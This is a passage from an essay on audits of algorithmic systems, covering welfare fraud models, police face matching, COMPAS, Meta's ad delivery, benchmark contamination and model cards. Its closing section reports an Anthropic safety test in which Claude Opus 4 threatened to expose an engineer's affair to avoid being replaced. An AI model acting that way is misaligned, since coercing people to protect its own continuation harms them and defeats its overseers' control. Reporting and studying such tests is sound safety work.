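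The city tried this first version on about a year's worth of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts re-check the flagged ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that their errors affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

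The team then tried to correct the model by changing how much each of the 3,400 past investigations in its training data counted. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, cases with serious errors now counted for less, and cases where the applicant had done nothing wrong counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western nationals. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, and in internal tests the model picked out problem applications 20 percent more accurately than caseworkers.

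The first version had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the corrective reweighting widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model might now treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women.

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also changed direction, and women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

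The excess flags are fairly easy to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the model had learned from a group with an unusually high share of suspicious cases. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score required for one. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. If the model replaced them, as Lighthouse Reports describes, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' earlier decisions.

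The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

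It's unclear how much disclosure had to do with this. The city had given Lighthouse Reports its code and documents soon after the newsroom asked for them in 2023, so officials knew outsiders were watching. But the journalists did not publish their investigation until 2025, and the city ended the pilot because of its own finding. Groot Wassink evidently had public criticism in mind. Even without it, he would have had trouble defending a model that sent more people to investigators and was right no more often.

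The work went back to the caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

The city described some of its safeguards in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff do not ask about religion or origin. The city concedes that it cannot prevent bias, because everyone has it. The extent of that bias is hard to judge from complaints. Between 2021 and 2023, residents made 301 complaints about how the department treated them, but the city does not sort these by type. Since 2020 it had registered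 only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject.

The letter also mentions a plan to keep checking people who arouse suspicion but add others chosen at random, which could reveal much more. If investigators check only the applications a caseworker distrusts, they can't find the errors she missed in the rest or learn whether she distrusts the wrong people. With random checks, the city could estimate how often each group makes mistakes and compare that with how often caseworkers suspect that group.

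Residents who look up Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register will find it listed as "Out of use", but they will not find out how the pilot went. The September 2025 version of the entry, *Researchworthiness*, still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff.

### Sweden's benefits agency

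Amsterdam handed over its files and dropped its system after one summer of live use, while Sweden's Social Insurance Agency fought disclosure and kept its system for about twelve years. From 2013, the Swedish agency used a machine learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 an official supervisory body concluded that the model failed on equal treatment, according to Lighthouse Reports, but the agency rejected this conclusion. From 2021 the agency also refused nearly all of Lighthouse's requests for information. Lighthouse eventually got the data behind the 2018 review from the supervisory body.

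In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) called on the agency to stop using such systems immediately. The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the agency took the model out of use during the inquiry. IMY has since closed the case.

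The regulator probably changed the agency's mind, since the agency had already known of the first critical finding for about seven years. The press mattered because it brought the regulator in. The journalists' data came from the earlier review, so their analysis could not show how the model was performing by 2024. Whether parents are now better off depends on how the agency chooses whom to investigate without the model.

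The Swedish agency's secrecy let it keep using its system for years, while Amsterdam's openness led to international coverage of its system's failure. Officials who want to protect a system could take these two cases as a reason for secrecy, which is unfortunate because secrecy is the right choice only if they care more about keeping the system than about whether it works.

### Screening calls about children

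Oregon and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded differently to the same press coverage. Both used tools that scored reports of child abuse or neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. In 2022 the Associated Press published a story about Allegheny's tool and research on its treatment of Black families. A US senator asked Oregon's Department of Human Services about racial bias in its tool. Johnson and colleagues recount that, two weeks after the story, the department decided to halt its four-year-old pilot. Allegheny County kept its tool.

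The research on Allegheny's tool found that staff would have investigated a larger share of Black children than of white children if they had simply followed the scores. But staff could overrule the scores, and Johnson and colleagues cite research in which social workers did so and reduced the disparities in final outcomes. A good test of such a tool would therefore compare staff who see its scores with staff who don't.

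The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in an American county, where chance determined whether the team screening a report about a child could see a risk score for it. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the team could see the score. Because access to the scores was random, differences between the families are unlikely to explain the result. This makes the trial much stronger evidence than any account of what happened after an agency dropped a tool.

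If Oregon's tool worked as well, ending it may have left some children less safe. But the trial tested a different tool in a different place, so it can't show whether that happened. Hospital records also don't measure the harm a needless investigation does to a family. And some critics would object even to a tool that reduced injuries. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more effective surveillance system can still help to separate families on a large scale, which greater accuracy would not fix.

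### Are people harder on a program than on a person?

When an auditor publishes a program's mistakes, readers see those mistakes and usually see nothing comparable about caseworkers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that seeing a statistical model make errors can lead people to reject it, even when they have also seen it outperform a person. Participants were asked to make predictions, such as how well business students would do on their course, and then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model at work, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

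If councillors react in the same way, publishing an audit of the town's housing program could lead them to replace it with caseworkers who do worse. The experiments cannot show that this happened in Amsterdam. In the experiments, the model was better, so people lost money by rejecting it, whereas Smart Check did no better than caseworkers in its pilot. The members of the Participation Council had also distrusted Smart Check before they saw any errors, and had long said that the existing process was discriminatory too. Such distrust may be hard to reduce, since even a right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly in a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

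Defenders of algorithms argue that an algorithm's errors are at least easier to find and correct than a person's. Amsterdam's team could run its model on a year of old applications, change the weights in the training data and run it again. Lighthouse Reports could test the model too. Its journalists sent code for city staff to run on the real records, and got back totals without seeing anyone's personal data. A caseworker can't decide last year's applications again as though she had never seen them, or ignore one consideration completely so that someone can measure its effect. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, complained that in Amsterdam "there was no attempt to correct [the bias] systematically" among caseworkers.

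This is a good argument for measuring algorithms, but it is weaker than it seems. Amsterdam had unusually good access to its own model, and the bias still reappeared in a form that earlier tests had not predicted. The city had also never checked how the model treated parents. Outsiders usually have much less access. In Jordan, for instance, officials refuse to say which poverty indicators an algorithm uses to allocate cash assistance. An algorithm that outsiders may not examine is no easier for them to audit than a caseworker, and a single fault in it can affect every application in the country.

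### When ending the system is right

Arkansas had strong reason to abandon its home-care algorithm, because no official could explain why it cut one recipient's hours. She could at least have asked a human assessor for the reason and disputed it. This holds even if the earlier assessors were inaccurate or inconsistent. A decision that nobody can explain is also hard to correct, and people who need help to get out of bed can't wait three years for a court to correct it.

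In other cases, people object to the system's purpose. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners valued automation because it took decisions away from people, such as nurse assessors, who had "too much empathy" to cut hours of care. Fixing errors in such a system may only make it better at cutting care.

Sometimes a system does so much damage that a close comparison is unnecessary, because caseworkers would be very unlikely to do as much harm without it. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The Netherlands falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. A risk-profiling algorithm played a part in the Dutch scandal, which brought down the government in 2021.

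Such cases have led some organisations to reject a whole class of systems. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits such systems for government ministries, would allow their use on welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. The disagreement is partly about principle. De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use past data to judge what a citizen will do, and lowering the error rate would not resolve that objection.

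Even where abandonment is right, it may achieve less than campaigners hope. Most owners in Johnson and colleagues' cases did not revisit decisions their algorithm had already made. British exam boards were an exception, replacing the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to the hundreds of others in a similar position. The algorithm's developer paid nothing. Vendors can also sell an abandoned product elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction program, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and carried on.

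### What to find out about the replacement

An audit that reports only the gap between two groups can lead a council to harm the people it wants to protect. Suppose women head half of the town's 1,000 eligible families. The program wrongly refuses 40 of these 500 families and 20 of the other 500, so the newspapers report that it is twice as likely to fail women. The council replaces the program with caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 50 families in each half. The gap disappears, but ten more families headed by women lose their money, as do thirty more of the others.

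To avoid this, the council would need to know how many mistakes caseworkers make in each group, counted in the same way and on similar applications. Records of successful appeals are a poor substitute, because many wrongly refused families never appeal. The council would do better to draw a random sample of past decisions, including those nobody had questioned, and have someone reconsider each without knowing the original result. It would also have to measure other things that matter to applicants, such as how long they wait and whether anyone can give them a reason for the decision.

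The council should also ask what the program would have become if it had stayed in use. Smart Check's staff believed they could improve it in another year, and the excess flags looked easy to fix. But their first attempt to remove the bias had ended with a bias in the opposite direction, so Amsterdam had good reason to doubt that a second would succeed. A realistic comparison would give a promised repair some weight, depending on how well earlier repairs had worked.

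By these standards, Amsterdam's decision does not look like a backfire. The model sent more people to investigators and chose them no better, so dropping it probably spared some applicants a needless investigation. Stopping may still have had a drawback, because the city had measured its caseworkers' bias while building a system to replace them, and officials had less reason to measure it again once the project ended. Classifying Oregon's decision would require figures on how its staff screened calls with and without the tool, and classifying Sweden's would require the same comparison for parents.

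## When do developers fix only what was measured?

Owners who keep a criticised system usually have to repair it, and the published criticism influences how they repair it. In the town's housing program, a repair aimed at families with irregular earnings will also help families who have just moved if the errors affecting both groups have the same cause and the supplier finds it. But a supplier that only wants a better score can stop well before finding that cause.

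### Guessing gender from a face

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from commercial face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. In two standard collections of test photographs, about 80 percent and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on both while failing on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale.

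Each program was wrong about fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, re-audit |
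|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies' error rates across all the photographs fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, so they did not close the gap by making their programs worse for other people. Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison group. If progress across the industry explained the gains, their programs should have improved too, but Amazon's error rate was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before they were criticised. The comparison is small, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their programs may once have been even worse. Still, publicity is the most likely reason that three competitors fixed the same fault within months.

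The re-audit used the original photographs, so the companies also knew what kind of test to expect. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own similar set of photographs, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17 percent. An outside re-audit was therefore useful even for a company that had made a real improvement.

However, all these gains are in guessing people's gender, which is a different task from identifying them and matters less to most people. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender feature. Face matching, which the police use to identify suspects, still has large gaps between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research on the program that performed best as of March 2025. It produced false matches 358 times as often among women over 65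 from West Africa as among men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. A ratio between two such extreme groups overstates the usual gap, but a company could have passed the 2019 re-audit with a matching program like this.

### British police and the match threshold

British police forces search for suspects with a program that compares a picture, often a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The program gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches and more false ones.

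The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the program for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in only some searches. In the rest, any result above the threshold was a mistake.

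| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, everyone | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the search picture. A high threshold almost removes that risk, but it opens a smaller gap between groups in how often the program finds the right person. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers. That gap could matter when the police are trying to identify a missing person.

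The police had a fix that required no new software, and they used it briefly. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

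Whether this was a reasonable decision depends on who had dropped off the lists. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8 percent of correct matches and removed every false one. If police pictures were equally clear, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong person. But many police pictures are blurred or badly lit, which can lower the score of a correct match. The forces could have settled the question by checking how many of their earlier leads had been right.

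The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's setting, the program finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the program reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the program more chances to find a lookalike.

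The public did not learn about the bias until December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office. Police forces could therefore argue for the lower threshold without answering anyone who might have argued for the people in the database. Forces saw a count of leads every week, but nobody counted the people whom officers questioned by mistake. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

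Publication has not yet led to a better program. The Home Office has a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, but it bought that program before publication. A newer version of the existing program might also have helped, but a developer's repair doesn't help people if the customer still uses the old version. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5, from 2020, when its maker had reached 5.9.

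In the meantime, the Home Office relied on trained staff to reject false matches and asked the police inspectorate to check how this worked. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, says that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. The program was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56 percent that forces had defended in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

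Disclosure probably did more for oversight than for the software. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a law on police face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards. That body could also examine the mix of people whom the police search for, which the laboratory found can affect who appears in the results more than the program's bias does. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 percent of the top false matches when the laboratory gave every group equal weight, but 9 percent when it weighted the searches to resemble police arrests. Even if the program were unbiased, most false matches would still fall on the groups that the police search for most.

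### Removing a label and changing a target

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label. Simonite (2018) tested the app on thousands of animal pictures for Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Grant and Hill (2023) reported in the New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* that the block was still in place.

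Deleting the word from the app's vocabulary was close to a purely cosmetic fix. It was worth doing quickly because it spared other people the same insult. But it didn't help the program tell faces apart, and the same confusion could still have affected labels that nobody had complained about. After eight years of rapid progress in image recognition, Google evidently still did not trust its program enough to restore the word.

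A repair to a health risk score was much more thorough. American hospitals used the score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were high enough to enrol them automatically, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

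The researchers could find the cause because they had the score's inputs and the patients' later health records, and knew what the score was designed to predict. The score predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so the score predicted costs accurately but understated Black patients' needs. Removing race from the data would not have helped, because the program did not use it.

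The score's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then built a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

Since the researchers measured bias by counting illnesses, a score that partly predicts illness was bound to do better on their measure. The measure is fair, because the programmes exist to help ill people. The 84 percent comes from a trial on past records, so it does not show how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enrol. The repair is promising because it corrected what the program was designed to predict. It should also help other people whose care costs less than their illness would suggest, such as those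 who live far from a clinic, although nobody had measured the score's effect on them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

US law forbids discrimination in housing ads. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed that Facebook allowed advertisers to exclude users by race. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, the company restricted how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads.

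That repair dealt with the advertisers' choices, but Facebook's software still selected which members of the chosen audience would see each advertisement, based partly on who seemed likely to click. Also in 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements with neutral targeting and found that the software delivered them unevenly by race and gender. A landlord who wanted to reach everyone could end up with a mostly white audience.

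In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivered ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines both the settlement and the Variance Reduction System, which Meta built to comply with it.

For each advertisement, Meta's system compares each group's share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience saw in the past month with that group's share of the advertisement's showings. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences. If men and women each saw 50 percent of all the advertisements, but men receive 40 percent of this one's showings and women 60 percent, the differences are 10 and 10, and the variance is 10 percent. When the variance is too high, the system changes the bids it makes on the advertiser's behalf, so that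 the advertisement wins more auctions for one group and fewer for the other. Meta had to keep the variance by race at or below 10 percent for 81 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings.

This target counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Using public data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta left out the largest 19 percent of advertisements, the rule would not cover 79 percent of all showings. They found no evidence that Meta had done this, but the agreement would allow it. The target also doesn't prevent levelling down, in which the gap closes because the better-served group is served worse and the other group is served no better.

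To test the system, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with a budget of $20 each. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. So Meta's system did what the agreement required. But the advertisements reached 10 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 percent more to reach each person.

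Six of the 36 pairs used an advertisement for a hair product that the software tended to show to Black women. In four of them, the advertisement reached fewer people in both comparison groups when the system was on. The researchers also labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system. Black users received about 43 to 44 percent of showings with the housing label and 55 to 60 percent with the job and credit labels, which is close to the 60 to 65 percent they received with no label. This comes from one advertisement and a few repetitions, but it is unusually direct evidence for a narrow fix, because Meta applied the same system much more weakly where it had no legal target to meet.

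These costs were avoidable. When the researchers divided a budget equally between four groups and ran a separate campaign for each, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Most advertisers don't know enough about their audience to do this, but Meta already estimates users' race for its own system and could do it for them.

It is uncertain whether the settlement helped people looking for a home. A Black family may now see more of the homes for rent in its area than before, or the same number while white families see fewer. None of the advertisements in the tests offered housing, because Meta requires a label on real housing offers and the researchers could not run them without it. The researchers also had to estimate Meta's baseline from advertisements run with the system switched on, which tends to make the system look accurate. The official reviewer,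 a consultancy that Meta pays, can't tell either, because it only checks the arithmetic on totals it receives from Meta and has no information on costs.

### When the published gap does not say what to repair

Unlike Meta and the government, who agreed on a number, the two sides in the dispute over COMPAS disagreed about which number mattered. COMPAS is the risk score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime.

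ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

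Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. Both sides' figures were correct, and by Northpointe's standard COMPAS did fairly well. Among those it rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why they could both be right. Four quantities describe how a score performs for a group:

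- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

These always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

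A score with the same PPV and FNR in two groups can still have different false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose the score flags 70 percent of future reoffenders (an FNR of 0.3), and 60 percent of the people it flags will reoffend (a PPV of 0.6). In a group of 300 with a base rate of 0.5, 150 people will reoffend. The score flags 105 of them and 175 people in all, so it wrongly flags 70 of the 150 who will not reoffend, or 47 percent. In a group of 300 with a base rate of 0.3, 90 people will reoffend. The score flags 63 of them and 105 people in all, so it wrongly flags 42 of the 210 who will not reoffend, or 20 percent.

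The score's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but it wrongly flags people who do not reoffend more than twice as often in the first group. The developer cannot prevent this while the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes. Lowering the first group's rate of wrong flags to 20 percent without making the flags less reliable would mean missing 70 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 percent.

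Northpointe therefore could not tell from a demand to "fix the bias" in COMPAS what it should change. Courts could have set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which would have reduced wrongful flags, but they would then have treated people with the same score differently depending on race. A more accurate score would reduce the conflict between reducing wrongful flags and treating equal scores equally, because all the errors would become rarer. The base rates may also be misleading, because they count new charges rather than new crimes. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's would reveal it.

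ProPublica's findings did not lead to an agreed fix. Two months after they appeared, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS if they received written warnings about its limits, including concerns about how it classified minority offenders. The disclosure was still valuable because it started the research that explained the conflict. But before a developer can act on a finding like this, someone has to decide which mistakes matter most. For a defendant who would be held in jail because of the score, being wrongly flagged is surely worse than getting a slightly less informative score.

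### Tests that developers can see in advance

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare language models, make this problem worse. Companies in the face analysis re-audit knew roughly what would be tested, but developers can often read a benchmark's questions and answers before testing their models. They may also train on them by accident, because people discuss popular benchmarks all over the internet.

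A hypothetical model can solve half of the questions of a certain kind. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 60 percent, because it gets 20 percent from memory and solves half of the remaining 80. Memorisation raises its published score by ten points without making it more useful.

In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) checked for memorisation by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released the problems. They found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 questions from AIME, an American contest. The best models also did impressively on new and harder competitions, so their ability was real, though memorisation had exaggerated it.

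SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software, had a similar problem. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only a description of each fault and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time for software in the benchmark, and at most 53 percent for other software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a widely used version of the benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs or other task details from memory. It also re-examined tasks that models often failed, and found that more than half had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. A developer that raised its score on those tasks would have been training its model to pass faulty tests.

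Scores can also rise without any training on the test if a developer tries many versions and publishes the best. If ten versions are equally good and luck typically moves a score by 2 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for a version it had tuned for conversation, but the version that people could download came 32nd.

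Hiding tests is an obvious way to keep models from memorising them. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) includes tasks from the private code of start-up companies, which developers could not have collected from the internet. GPT-5 solved 23 percent of the public tasks and 15 percent of the private ones. The private code may also be harder, so the gap is an upper estimate of how much familiarity with the public code helped.

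A hidden test only works if the developer cannot see it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. Secrecy also does not stop a developer from submitting 27 versions and keeping the best result. To prevent that, Singh and colleagues recommend limiting private submissions and barring developers from withdrawing scores. Outsiders also cannot check a hidden test for faulty questions like those in SWE-bench, so its owner has to let someone independent inspect it.

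Repeat audits can combine the advantages of both if the auditors publish their method and change the questions each time. Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit would have been even more informative with photographs of different people and a second task, such as matching faces. An auditor who returns to the town's housing program should likewise draw a fresh sample of applications and include families who have recently moved. If the error rate has fallen for families with irregular earnings but not for those who have recently moved, the council will know that the supplier fixed only what the first audit measured.

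## Do AI companies pay a price for publishing unflattering test results?

If newspapers, customers and courts punish companies that admit faults and leave their silent rivals alone, a developer that can't improve a disappointing test score has good reason to withhold it. Disclosure would then backfire, because other developers would publish less and the public would know less about AI models in general than if the first company had said nothing. This happens only if candid companies lose something by publishing and others become more secretive as a result.

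### What model cards leave out

Most developers never volunteered much bad news in the first place. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download. In October 2022 it hosted about 75,000 models, and 32,111 of them (43 percent) had a model card. These included most of the popular ones, since they accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. The researchers searched for keywords to find out which sections the cards contained:

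| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more willing to describe how they had built a model than to say where it failed. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to show results for each group separately. Some of these gaps probably reflect haste rather than concealment. Software had written about 85 percent of the environmental sections, which suggests that developers disclose more when it takes no effort.

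Model cards have since become more common, but not necessarily more informative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found one for 67 percent of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models there in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 percent had some safety information, but this was often a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, it found 19.5 percent of the model-card information it looked for, though it may have missed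 details scattered through ordinary text.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a more detailed model card attracts users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. For the first 26 models, the new cards made no visible difference. For the other 16, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, while the comparison group's did not change significantly. The two batches may have differed because the first coincided with the Thanksgiving holiday, or by chance. The experiment tested fuller documentation, so it doesn't show how users respond to bad results.

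Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related terms in its model card. Downloads depended instead on which company had made the model. If users strongly preferred or avoided models with frank cards, one would expect some relationship, but counting terms doesn't distinguish a frank admission from a standard warning.

### The blackmail test

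The companies with the most capable models publish much longer documents, and journalists read them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language model Claude Opus 4, published that May, runs to 120 pages. It describes a safety test in which the model worked at a fictional company and could read internal emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

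Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, according to a passage from the card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The testers built the scenario to leave the model a choice between accepting replacement and manipulating someone, so the 84 percent figure does not estimate how often it would blackmail anyone in a real office. The test does show that the model was capable of blackmail, and Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models.

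Newspapers and websites covered the test widely. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional, and Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived", but people who saw only the headlines would not have known this. On social media, many people were angrier about another test, in which the model had reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some critics said they now distrusted both the model and Anthropic.

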